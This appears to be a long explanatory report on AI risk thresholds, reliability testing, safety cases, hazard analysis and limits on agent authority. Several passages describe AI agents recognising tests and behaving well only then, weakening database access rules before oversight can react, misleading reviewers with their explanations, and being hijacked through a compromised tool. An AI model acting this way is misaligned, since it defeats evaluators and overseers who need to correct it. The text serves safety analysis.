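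In Britain, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* suggests that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is normally unacceptable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It treats a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The chance of an accident at a major industrial site that could kill 50 or more people should be no more than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE calls these figures guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite" because most industries do much better.

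The ALARP rule is useful for AI agents because people can apply it with a very poor estimate of probability. By the logic of the Edwards case, Railway should have applied its cheap 48-hour deletion delay to its API from the start, even though lost bookings fall outside the health and safety law that the case interpreted. The rule is less useful for deciding whether to train a model that might help cause a pandemic. Almost no precaution would be grossly disproportionate to a harm of that size, so the decision again depends on how likely the harm is.

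### Numerical risk tiers for advanced AI

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting advanced AI systems by expected harm and deciding in advance how to respond to each tier. In an illustrative grid of severity and likelihood, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. The developer would classify a system several times, from before its main training run until after release, and would not deploy it if safeguards could not reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

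Risk thresholds can be compared with those of other industries only if they are stated as numbers, not as labels such as "High". If "serious harm" meant 50 deaths and the 1% applied to a year, the example would allow a risk 50 times the British limit for a chemical works.

Numerical risk estimates can also be combined across developers. Caputo and colleagues stress that society bears the risk from all developers together, although each company assesses only its own. If ten developers each ran an independent 1% risk of the same catastrophe in a year, the combined risk would be nearly 10%. Stating a number also makes it harder for a company to redefine "acceptable" after it has built the model, and means that someone has to defend the figure in public.

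Critics of numerical tiers have good reason to worry about false precision. Estimates of a rare attack often multiply the chances of several steps. Ziosi and colleagues describe one such method for cyberattacks. It sets a baseline for an attack without AI and uses benchmark scores to estimate how much AI changes each step. Suppose an attack has five steps and each estimate could be three times too high or too low. If all five errors are in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 243 (3^5). Even if the errors are independent, it could easily be wrong by a factor of 12. The true risk behind a published "0.3%" could then be anywhere from a few in 10,000 to a few in 100.

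AI also has no record of past catastrophes to check the estimates against. Nuclear regulators had few core meltdowns to learn from either. In 1987 the Commission's advisory committee conceded a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk", according to the NRC history, but it still expected regulators to make more balanced and consistent decisions with numbers than without them. Regulators had probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood of a rare accident from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, and those parts had failed often enough for engineers to measure the rates.

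However, the 1983 version of the nuclear goals left out sabotage because the Commission saw no basis for measuring that risk. This gap matters for AI because a terrorist using a model to make a weapon, or a model working against its overseers, is much more like sabotage than equipment failure.

The case for numerical risk estimates is therefore strongest for common failures of deployed agents and for ordinary cybercrime, where small incidents are frequent and recorded, and weakest for loss of control. Caputo and colleagues largely accept this. Where the error bars are too wide, they would describe scenarios instead, and use capability thresholds only if scenarios fail too. A wide range published with its assumptions is still more useful than an adjective such as "low", as long as nobody treats the lower end as permission to go ahead.

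### What failure-free testing can show

The most direct way to show that a system meets a numerical target is to run it many times and count the failures. The chance of n trials without a failure is again (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that each one fails. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs a run so long that a system failing at rate p would get through it no more than 5% of the time:

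(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The number of trials is therefore:

n ≈ 3/p

A tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support the claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. With a thousand copies running in parallel, the test would still take 340 years.

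Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatal crash to support a claim that they were at least as safe. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A commercial fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving 150 miles a day, would take about 20 months, but the public would bear the risk while the company collected the evidence.

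Some claims about software agents are easier to test. The firm in the earlier example needed an error rate of one in a million per task to keep its risk of ruin to 1% over 10,000 tasks. Demonstrating that rate takes 3 million failure-free tasks, which would cost £300,000 at 10p each. The result holds only if the trial tasks resemble the real ones, errors are independent and somebody notices every failure. The agent must also stay the same, so a new version of the model would need another £300,000 of testing.

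A 95% confidence level means that an agent failing at exactly the forbidden rate would have about a 5% chance of passing the test, not that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. If 20 suppliers each tested an agent that failed at that rate, about one would pass by luck. That supplier would advertise its result and the others would not, so buyers would see only the pass.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that statistical methods could not establish the very low failure rates required of such software without an impractical amount of testing. They found that models that extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs did not remove the need for that testing. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued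 that the most demanding reliability requirements were often at or beyond the limit of what engineers could demonstrate. In 2011, they recalled that they had written the paper in response to aviation-style targets of one failure in a billion hours.

Faster computers have not changed how much testing is needed to demonstrate ultra-high reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but acknowledges that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate reliability that high.

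Measuring reliability is still useful. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least some useful cases, and that in those cases a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Only modest targets are within reach, but a hospital or warehouse would benefit greatly from knowing whether its agent fails once in 100 tasks or once in 10,000.

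### How other industries manage with less testing

Aircraft fly with safety-critical software without 340,000 years of testing. Instead, engineers combine several kinds of evidence, each of which replaces some of the testing with an assumption.

Redundancy is the most familiar way to reduce the testing needed. Two independent channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Testing one channel to the 100,000-hour level takes 300,000 hours, which 35 units can complete in a year. This saving depends on the channels being independent, and confirming independence by experiment means looking for joint failures, which would again take 3 billion hours. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to using separately written versions of a program as backups for each other. In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of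 one program written separately and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

The FAA expects manufacturers to study whether a single event, such as a burst tyre or a maintenance error, could disable several channels. Two agents built on the same model are much less independent than Knight and Leveson's programmers were.

Engineers can also put a simple, verified part between a complicated system and the harm, as in runtime assurance. Suppose an AI issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and a limiter fails to block one such command in 100,000. A dangerous command then gets through about once in 100 million hours, but testers only have to show that the AI meets the 1,000-hour figure. Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that designers must plan for this from the start, because the analysis is manageable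 only if few components interact, and in simple ways. The limiter must also be able to recognise the danger, which is rarely possible when the AI's output is something like an email.

Prior evidence can also reduce the amount of testing needed. The FAA accepts service experience from other aircraft if the manufacturer shows that it applies to the new installation. For complex software, it also relies on disciplined checks of the requirements, design and code. Suppose such evidence makes engineers 90% sure that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw, and that the flaw, if present, would cause a failure once in 1,000 tasks. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the chance that the flaw is present falls from 10% to about 0.5%. But if the flaw would cause a failure only once in a million tasks, the chance stays at almost 10%. The engineers' confidence about rare flaws therefore comes almost entirely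 from what they believed before testing. For an AI agent, that belief usually rests on evidence from an earlier version of the model, which may have behaved differently.

Staged exposure means starting with a few low-risk uses and expanding as the record grows, as Yokogawa did at Fadhili. It limits the harm from a failure while people are still learning, but the record may justify less expansion than people expect. In a simple statistical model that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand, a system that has run for t hours without failing has only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. For a 95% chance of no failure in the next stage, that stage can be only about one-nineteenth as long as the record so far.

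Companies usually expand much faster because they have other reasons for confidence, or because they could tolerate a failure. Staging also works best when small failures warn of large ones. Caputo and colleagues expect such warnings in cybersecurity, where attackers will probably use AI against weak systems before strong ones. A flaw that appears only when an agent gains much greater authority would give no such warning.

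### A safety case for an agent in a hospital

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear operators must submit one that covers their plant's hazards and shows that they have reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. According to Behrens and Özcan, the regulator reviews each case individually, and operators must update theirs when they make significant changes.

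Suppose a hospital wants an agent to clear unused storage volumes from its records system every night. The agent would make about 20 deletions a night, or 7,300 a year. The hospital will accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the agent permanently destroys patients' records, because a doctor without them might miss an allergy or an earlier diagnosis. The safety case divides the claim that the agent meets this limit into three smaller claims.

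| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a volume that is still needed at most once in 1,000 deletions | The trials use the same kinds of volumes as the real work | 3,000 trial deletions on a copy of the system, none of them wrong |
| Staff miss at most 1 wrong deletion in 100 | The system holds deleted volumes for a week, and programs report errors when a volume is missing | 300 drills, and staff caught every deletion |
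| The backup fails at most once in 1,000 restorations | The backups are in a separate account that the agent cannot reach | 3,000 test restorations, all successful |

At these rates, the agent could make 7.3 wrong deletions a year. Staff would miss 0.073 a year, and the backup would fail to restore 0.000073 a year. That is about one permanent loss in 14,000 years, which is within the tolerance. Each row holds with 95% confidence, so all three hold together with at least 85% confidence. No single test showed a failure rate close to the final figure, and the hospital needed only 6,300 trials to support it.

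The weakest assumption is that the three protections fail independently. Suppose the hospital's inventory wrongly lists an old but important archive as unused. The agent relies on the inventory and deletes the archive. No program reports an error because nobody opens the archive that week. The backup software also skips volumes marked as unused, so it discarded its copy months ago. If such a mistake happened once in 50 years, the true risk would be 200 times the hospital's tolerance. The trials would not reveal this if the testers had picked their volumes from the same inventory.

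The hospital could have the backup software keep every volume for a year, whatever its label, which would require more storage. It would also have to repeat the 3,000 trial deletions whenever the developer replaced the model, though it could still rely on the evidence about staff and backups. A good safety case shows which evidence a change has invalidated.

### Simulated edge cases

Ordinary trials rarely include unusual cases such as an archive with the wrong label, so testers have to look for them deliberately. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a program that runs on one laptop and automates this search in tests of a simulated robot, which must visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. One language model invents room layouts, a second criticises them, and the simulator runs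 the revised versions. If the robot crashes often or reaches too few of its tiles, the program requests similar layouts; otherwise it requests different ones.

The resulting failures can be used in a safety case. Hodge and colleagues start with the claim that the risk of collision is as low as reasonably practicable, divide it into smaller claims about the robot's navigation, and attach the logs and scores as evidence. Each failure reveals a previously unknown hazard that engineers can then fix or guard against. The hospital could do something similar with volumes that two departments share, or archives that a court has ordered it to keep.

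A search for difficult cases cannot provide a failure rate by itself. If the robot crashes in 30 of 100 invented layouts, its risk in service depends on how often real rooms resemble those layouts. If one room in 10,000 does, these layouts add a crash risk of about 3 in 100,000 per room. If nobody knows the frequency, the 30 crashes show only that the problem exists. A search that finds no failures is also limited evidence of safety, because the simulator may leave out something that causes crashes in real rooms.

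### Systems that behave differently when tested

All of this testing relies on a system behaving the same way in trials as it does at work. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers designed the software to do this, but an AI model could learn to distinguish tests from real work without anyone intending it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that increasingly capable systems may undermine the accuracy of assessments of them. Anthropic acknowledges that this may affect its own tests.

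This can greatly weaken the statistical evidence. Suppose the hospital's agent recognises 90% of its trials as trials and is always careful when it does. Only 300 of the 3,000 trial deletions then provide evidence of its normal behaviour. They support a failure rate of 1 in 100, ten times the rate claimed in the safety case. If the agent recognises every trial, the trials provide no such evidence. The hospital does not know what proportion the agent recognises, so it cannot correct for the effect.

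The hospital could instead give the agent real requests and have a person decide, out of the agent's sight, whether each deletion goes ahead, so that a trial looks the same to the agent as live work. This would reveal everyday carelessness, but not behaviour that the agent reserves for a rare opportunity. The delay and the backup do not depend on what the agent has concluded about its situation, so it makes sense to rest most of the safety argument on them.

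### Confirmation bias and the reply to it

*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) objects that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the fire hazard.

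The same problem can arise when AI does the checking. Hodge and colleagues saw what they call confirmation bias when a language model criticised its own scenarios, which is partly why they used a different model as the critic.

Defenders of safety cases reply that bias also affects checklists and test reports, and that a written argument at least lets others see and challenge its assumptions. Haddon-Cave recommended making safety cases shorter and easier to understand rather than abolishing them, and proposed calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. Some engineers now write down the reasons to doubt each claim and then look for evidence that would remove each doubt.

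This reply is convincing only if someone other than the author has the time, access and motive to find the flaw. A company that wants to launch an agent next month has little reason to pay for that search, so a regulator or insurer may have to require it. At the hospital, a second team could spend a week looking for any single mistake that would delete a volume, hide the deletion and remove the backup. They would have a fair chance of finding the inventory label, which the people who wrote the safety case had no particular reason to question.

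## Hazard analysis for autonomous AI

Engineers use hazard analysis to look, before any harm occurs, for the states and sequences of events that could cause it. The mislabelled archive at the hospital is an awkward case because the hospital loses its records even though nothing breaks.

Engineers have two views of how accidents happen. In the older view, a part fails, and so do the parts that should have contained the failure. In the other, every part works as its designers intended, but their interaction causes harm. The robotaxis that blocked San Francisco during the power cut fit the second view, since each car requested help much as it was meant to. Each view has its own methods of analysis, and an analyst who uses only one set will miss hazards that the other would reveal.

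### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from one unwanted outcome, the top event, and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. The analyst joins failures with an AND gate if all of them must happen, and with an OR gate if any one is enough. An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of both techniques to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

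Take the tower in a gas plant where solvent meets gas, and suppose that an AI controls the liquid level at the bottom. The top event is high-pressure gas breaking through into the low-pressure vessel downstream. For that to happen, the level must fall too far AND the low-level trip must fail. The trip fails if its sensor misses the low level OR its valve sticks. Suppose the AI lets the level fall too far once in ten years, the sensor misses one low level in 100, and the valve sticks one time in 200. Then, ignoring the tiny chance that sensor and valve fail together:

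chance that the trip fails = 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015

gas breaks through = 0.1 × 0.015 = 0.0015 times a year, or once in about 670 years

A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that produces the top event only if all of them occur. This tree has two: a low level with a missed reading, and a low level with a stuck valve. The missed reading accounts for two thirds of the risk, so the plant would gain more from a better sensor than from a better valve.

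The event tree starts with the low level and continues past the breakthrough. Suppose the downstream vessel has a relief valve that fails once in 100 demands.

| After the level falls too far | Calculation (times a year) | Roughly how often |
|---|---|---|
| The trip works and production stops | 0.1 × 0.985 | Once in 10 years |
| The trip fails, but the relief valve vents the gas | 0.1 × 0.015 × 0.99 | Once in 670 years |
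| The trip and the relief valve both fail, and the vessel may burst | 0.1 × 0.015 × 0.01 | Once in 67,000 years |

Now suppose that the AI and the trip use the same level sensor. If the sensor sticks at a high reading, the AI opens the outlet to bring the level down and drains the tower. The trip does nothing, because the reading still shows plenty of liquid. If the sensor sticks like this once in 50 years, gas breaks through about 13 times as often as the fault tree predicted. The arithmetic in the tree was correct, but the analyst had treated the failures of the AI and the trip as independent, when a single stuck sensor causes both.

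Models of AI risk have the same weakness on a larger scale. According to Jackson and colleagues, most of them assume that the steps of a scenario are independent, which is rarely justified. For example, a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Analysts can include these dependencies, but five parameters have 10 pairs and ten parameters have 45. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the related example of an analyst who treats every phishing attempt as independent of the others. Real attackers learn from their first 100 failures, so the analyst underestimates the chance that an attempt eventually succeeds.

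### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment uses such trees to list possible accidents, each with a likelihood and a severity. Unlike a reactor, a general-purpose model does not divide into parts with known failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares assessing such a model to modelling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

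They replace the list of parts with a list of what they call aspects. These cover the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its affordances (such as the tools and access it has) and the areas of life in which it could do harm. The assessment then goes as follows:

1. The assessors choose an aspect, such as access to a payment system. They consider what harm would become possible if that aspect were as strong as it could plausibly be and everything else stayed the same.
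2. They write scenarios that lead step by step from the aspect to a harm. Some must involve the AI failing at its job, and others must involve it succeeding at something nobody wanted.
3. They give each scenario one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic.
4. They estimate the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened, and combine the estimates. The result goes into one of nine likelihood bands, which run from odds of between 1:1 and 1:10 down to less than one in a trillion.
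5. A table converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9, and a report card shows the highest level in each group of aspects.

The assessors also write down their evidence and assumptions. If team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning, revise their estimates and keep the highest remaining one.

The probabilities come from tests, monitoring, theory and expert judgement. In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, a red team (a group that deliberately tries to make a system misbehave) gets past a safety filter in 30% of its attempts. That figure is partial evidence for the probability of one step in a scenario.

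Suppose assessors are considering an attack on a power company. They are 90% sure that the model could help with such an attack, and they estimate a 1 in 10 chance that somebody tries it this year. They use the red team's figure of 30% for the chance of getting past the filter, and they estimate a 1 in 100 chance that the attack causes a blackout. The risk of a blackout from such an attack this year is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.00027, or about 1 in 3,700. But if an attacker can try the filter ten times, with an independent 30% chance each time, the probability of getting past it at least once is 97% (1 − 0.7^10), which raises the risk to about 1 in 1,100.

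Both answers lie between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, so an assessor who uses tenfold bands would put them in the same band. This is a good argument for using bands. But only the 30% came from a test; the other figures are judgements, and a tenfold error in the 1 in 10 or the 1 in 100 would move the result to a different band.

Wisakanto and colleagues admit that people find it hard to tell one very small probability from another, that nobody can properly validate predictions of events that have never happened, and that the examples in their workbook may narrow the assessors' imagination. Another weakness is that the report card shows only the highest level, so ten separate scenarios, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, look the same as one, although the chance that at least one of them happens is about 1 in 100. A careful reader can correct for this with a second output, which counts the scenarios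 at each combination of severity and likelihood.

### Accidents as failures of control

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on the engineer Nancy Leveson's theory that accidents are control problems, which occur when nothing keeps a system within safe limits. A broken part is one possible cause. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, also lists flawed assumptions, missing requirements, human confusion and interactions between systems.

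The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is the standard guide for engineers who use STPA on real projects. STPA has four steps. The analysts first agree which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. Next they go through every command and work out when it would be unsafe. Finally they write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe command could arise or how a correct command could fail to take effect.

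Much of this work concerns a controller's process model, which is the STPA term for its picture of the process it controls. The controller acts on that picture, which can be wrong or out of date. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out that a controller can be a person, a team, a computer program or an AI agent. One diagram can therefore show an agent, the engineer who gives it tasks and the safety team that oversees both.

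In the gas tower, an analyst using STPA would consider when opening the outlet valve is unsafe, such as when the level is already low. The analyst would then look for reasons the AI might open it anyway, such as a false high reading from the level sensor, and could easily notice that the trip uses the same sensor. A fault tree can also include the shared sensor, but only if the person drawing it has thought of it.

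STPA produces no probabilities. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, like those at Fadhili, describes STPA as a worst-case analysis. If a state could lead to a loss under bad enough conditions, the analysts write a requirement to prevent it, however unlikely those conditions are. This makes them less likely to dismiss a rare hazard, but it can leave them with a very long list and no indication of where to start.

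### A stop command that comes too late

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a coding agent inside a generic AI company. The losses they consider include people losing control of the company's code and infrastructure, and the hazards include safeguards that do not match what the model can do. In their control structure, safety staff oversee the work and can shut down a running copy of the agent, software engineers direct the agent, and the agent changes the company's code.

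STPA analysts check every command for four kinds of error. For the stop command, they look like this:

| Kind of error | What it means for the stop command |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The agent goes on producing harmful code |
| The controller gives it when it is unsafe to do so | A normal agent stops halfway through a change and leaves the system corrupted |
| The timing or order is wrong | The agent stops after the harmful code is already in use |
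| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | Nothing, because a shutdown is a single act |

Carlucci and colleagues then look for reasons the command might come too late. The staff may know what to do but have to wait for permission. The warning may be stuck in a queue or buried among thousands of routine messages. Or the command may arrive promptly by the staff's standards, but after automated systems have already picked up the harmful code.

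Suppose an agent weakens the access rules for a database. A reviewer misses the problem, and the change goes live 10 minutes after the agent's session ends. The monitoring system examines only completed sessions, and its warning reaches a person 30 minutes after the session ends, a delay that Carlucci and colleagues take from OpenAI's description of its own monitoring. The engineer on duty needs another 15 minutes to get approval. The stop command takes one minute and works perfectly. By then, 46 minutes have passed since the session ended, and the database has been exposed for 36 minutes.

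The reviewer made a mistake, but the company has monitoring and a stop command for such mistakes, and both worked as specified. Improving the stop command could save at most one minute. Letting the engineer act without approval would save 15 minutes, but the database would still be exposed for 21. The company has to make the monitoring much faster or hold each change until the monitoring has finished. Stopping the agent does not restore the old rules, so somebody also has to reverse the change and find out who used the opening.

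To address this problem, Carlucci and colleagues require that, for any action that matters to safety, oversight be able to detect a fault and intervene faster than the AI can act. Where it cannot, the system must detect the lag and either slow the AI down or hold its output until oversight catches up. If the lag has already caused a loss, the company must stop the AI, audit everything it did while oversight was behind, repair the harm and change the design before restarting.

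The rule is a useful test because a company can apply it with a stopwatch. No human supervisor could have met it in the nine seconds that the PocketOS deletion took, so a hold such as Railway's 48-hour delay was the only realistic way to comply. Holds also slow the agent down. If the company holds every change for 46 minutes, and each change depends on the one before, the agent can make only about ten changes in an eight-hour day. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which changes matter to safety, and may misjudge a dangerous change as harmless. When delaying an action is itself dangerous, as when a van has to brake, the oversight has to be automatic.

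Timing errors may be the hardest to prevent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) singles out commands with the wrong timing or duration as particularly challenging, because people and AI systems can work at very different speeds.

### Gaps in the published record

Carlucci and colleagues define "loss of control" as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. This is a more modest meaning than the permanent escape the term often suggests. By this definition, a company can lose control of an agent that has no hidden aims.

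Carlucci and colleagues built their generic company from public material, including the developers' safety frameworks, risk reports and California's SB 53, and gave it reasonable safeguards. The company restricts what agents can access, monitors their sessions and normally has people review their code. The researchers then used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which meant reading the material as if it were the design for a control system and checking that every task has somebody to do it, a means of doing it and feedback on the result.

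They found about 50 points on which the design was incomplete or inconsistent. The published record is fairly detailed about monitoring, access controls and code review, although even there it is often unclear whether a control is fast or extensive enough. It is much thinner on who is in charge. Carlucci and colleagues could not find a named owner for four tasks:

- keeping the agent's access rights up to date
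- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and preparing the summaries that California requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model
- reporting incidents to the regulator

Similarly, the record describes a list of commands the agent may run without approval, but not who writes the list. If exceptions accumulate, nobody is clearly responsible for noticing.

The most striking gap is in the authority to narrow the company's use of a model. A senior safety officer can allow temporary internal use before a full audit is complete, but Carlucci and colleagues found nobody with a matching power to restrict that use. Their own table weakens this finding slightly, because it lists the same officer as having a general power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The record still doesn't identify a person who would withdraw a model already in use when confidence in it falls.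 OpenAI has partly filled this gap since the study appeared in June, at least for training and evaluations, by telling its safety, security and research teams when to stop an activity.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may well have owners for all these tasks without having published their names. Outsiders cannot tell whether they do, and this matters most for legal duties. If a task has no owner, the 15 minutes for approval in the earlier example could become several hours while people work out whose approval they need.

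### How safeguards wear away

A company can assign every task and still become less safe over time. Carlucci and colleagues studied this with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which analysts use to examine how ordinary variation in people's work can combine into an accident without any single control failing. The researchers describe four patterns.

In the first pattern, several controls loosen together. The company grants a few more exceptions, removes alerts that have never caught anything and leaves its review rules unchanged while the agents write more code. Each decision is sensible on its own, but all come from the same pressure to work faster. Suppose four independent controls each miss one fault in ten, so that one in 10,000 gets past all of them. If each control slips until it misses two in ten, 16 in 10,000 get through. That is 16 times as many, although anyone inspecting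 a single control would see only that its miss rate had doubled.

Upgrading the agent to a new model can create a similar gap immediately, because the company tuned its monitoring to the old agent's behavior. The new agent may make different mistakes, or be able to do things that nobody wrote an alert for.

The third pattern develops more slowly. The agent reads the company's code before adding to it, so after some months it is learning from its own earlier work. It has also written many of the tests. If it consistently misunderstands a security rule, the misunderstanding ends up in both the code and the tests that should catch it, so an engineer who compares the two will find that they agree.

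An agent's explanation of its code can mislead the person who reviews it. After reading a clear account of why a change is safe, the reviewer checks whether the code matches that account instead of considering what else the code might do. More time would not necessarily help, since even a careful reviewer has read the same explanation. A company could test this cheaply by hiding the explanation from half its reviewers and comparing how many planted faults each group finds.

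Carlucci and colleagues have not shown that any of these patterns is happening. They had only public documents, which describe how the work is supposed to go, whereas FRAM is meant for analysts who can watch people at work. FRAM also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls. They discarded two further patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was a matter of ordinary software quality. This makes the remaining four more credible, but only the companies have the records that could confirm them.

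All three methods depend heavily on judgement. Another team with the same documents would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues also used a language model to write about 250 loss scenarios, which they checked, and a second copy of the model to sort them into 35 general types. They warn that using the model may have skewed the selection and that the list may be incomplete. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools for hazard analysis and identifies several ways they can go wrong. For instance, a tool might fail to log a call to the model, or somebody might tamper with the system description and so steer the whole analysis. An analyst using such a tool needs to check for these problems as well as for wrong answers.

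### The dispute over numbers

Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank the hazards they found, because a ranking based only on public documents would seem more reliable than it was. They argue that every stage of a numerical estimate fails for loss of control. Analysts have no agreed way to divide a loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of how models tend to behave are too immature to supply the missing figures.

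Wisakanto and colleagues accept most of the premises but draw a different conclusion. A company that deploys an agent has in effect decided that the risk is small enough, even if no one wrote down a figure. They prefer an explicit estimate, even one accurate only to the nearest power of ten, because others can then challenge its assumptions. They argue that a probability well below 1% would still matter for a global catastrophe, so precision is less important than it seems. Touzet and colleagues add that numbers help identify which step of a scenario most needs a safeguard, though they share the worry about false precision.

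Some people from both sides, including Wisakanto and two contributors to the Carlucci study, Fillingham and Kryś, have since written a paper with Jackson and others. They acknowledge that validating a risk model requires comparing it with real outcomes, but that these models are meant to avoid waiting for such outcomes. Participants at the workshop that led to the paper suggested that many current methods give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. A company can use such an estimate to help choose between safeguards, but not to show that a system is safe.

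A hazard analysis can sometimes compare two risks without enough information to estimate the total risk. Suppose an agent writes equal amounts of research code and infrastructure code, and reviewers miss half the harmful changes in research code but only one in 20 in infrastructure code. Nobody knows how often the agent makes harmful changes, but if it is equally likely to make them in both places, ten times as many get through in research code. If harm there would be about as serious, the company should probably improve the review of research code first. The company still could not tell a regulator how likely a catastrophe was.

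Carlucci and colleagues are therefore right to refuse to give a total, but they also refuse to rank anything, which leaves developers with some 50 gaps and no order in which to close them. They expect developers to set their own priorities using incident histories and records of how much code the reviewers handle. They also recommend that developers give full operational data to a designated auditor in confidence and publish only summaries, since the details could help an attacker. With that data, the auditor could check the priorities as well as the list of hazards.

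Analysts can also use the two approaches in sequence. They can find the late stop command with STPA, then use an event tree to estimate how often a warning arrives after a change has gone live. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined, from nuclear power to finance, combine fixed safety requirements with probability estimates.

Some of the most useful numbers are measured times rather than probabilities. A company can plant a harmless faulty change and time how long the change takes to go live, how long the warning takes to reach a person and how long that person needs to stop the agent. If the change is live after 10 minutes and the agent stops after 46, the company has a problem to fix, whatever the chance that the agent will misbehave.

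## Limits on authority and human approval

A company that needs 46 minutes to stop an agent can try to react faster. It can also reduce what the agent can do in that time by allowing it fewer actions and requiring a person to approve some of those that remain.

### Ability, permission and discretion

An agent's capabilities depend on its model and tools, while its permissions depend on which requests other systems will accept from it. Its discretion is narrower still and covers only what it may do without asking.

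Suppose an agent pays a hospital's suppliers. It can fill in a payment form for any amount. The bank accepts its payments only up to £20,000 and only to registered suppliers. The hospital lets it pay up to £2,000 on its own, and finance staff must approve anything larger.

At PocketOS, the agent could send a delete command, and Railway's systems accepted the token it had found as permission, but nobody had meant to let the agent decide whether to delete data. The company's safety rules were only instructions to the model, unlike a bank's payment limit, which would block a £30,000 payment over that limit whatever the model had concluded.

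*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction into a series of levels for agents that run networks and cloud services. Three lists define each level: the tools that only read, the tools that change something, and the gates that the agent cannot bypass. The paper also separates proposing a change from carrying it out. When a web service slows down, an agent at a low level reads the logs. An agent at a higher level drafts a fix for an engineer to apply, and one near the top applies the fix itself, first to a few servers, with an automatic reversal if errors rise.

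In a survey of 185 records, from experiments to official standards, the evidence is comparatively strong for agents that read and diagnose. It is much less complete for the agents with the most authority, which change configurations or run in a continuous loop.

### Least privilege and limits on rate and spending

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies and published in May 2026, illustrates the risk of broader access with a scenario. To avoid friction, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The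 logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with little access gets a trusted program to use its greater access for them.

The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, issuing credentials that expire, and checking permission at every request. An agent checked only at start-up can keep using a permission that has since been withdrawn. The agencies also recommend prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges.

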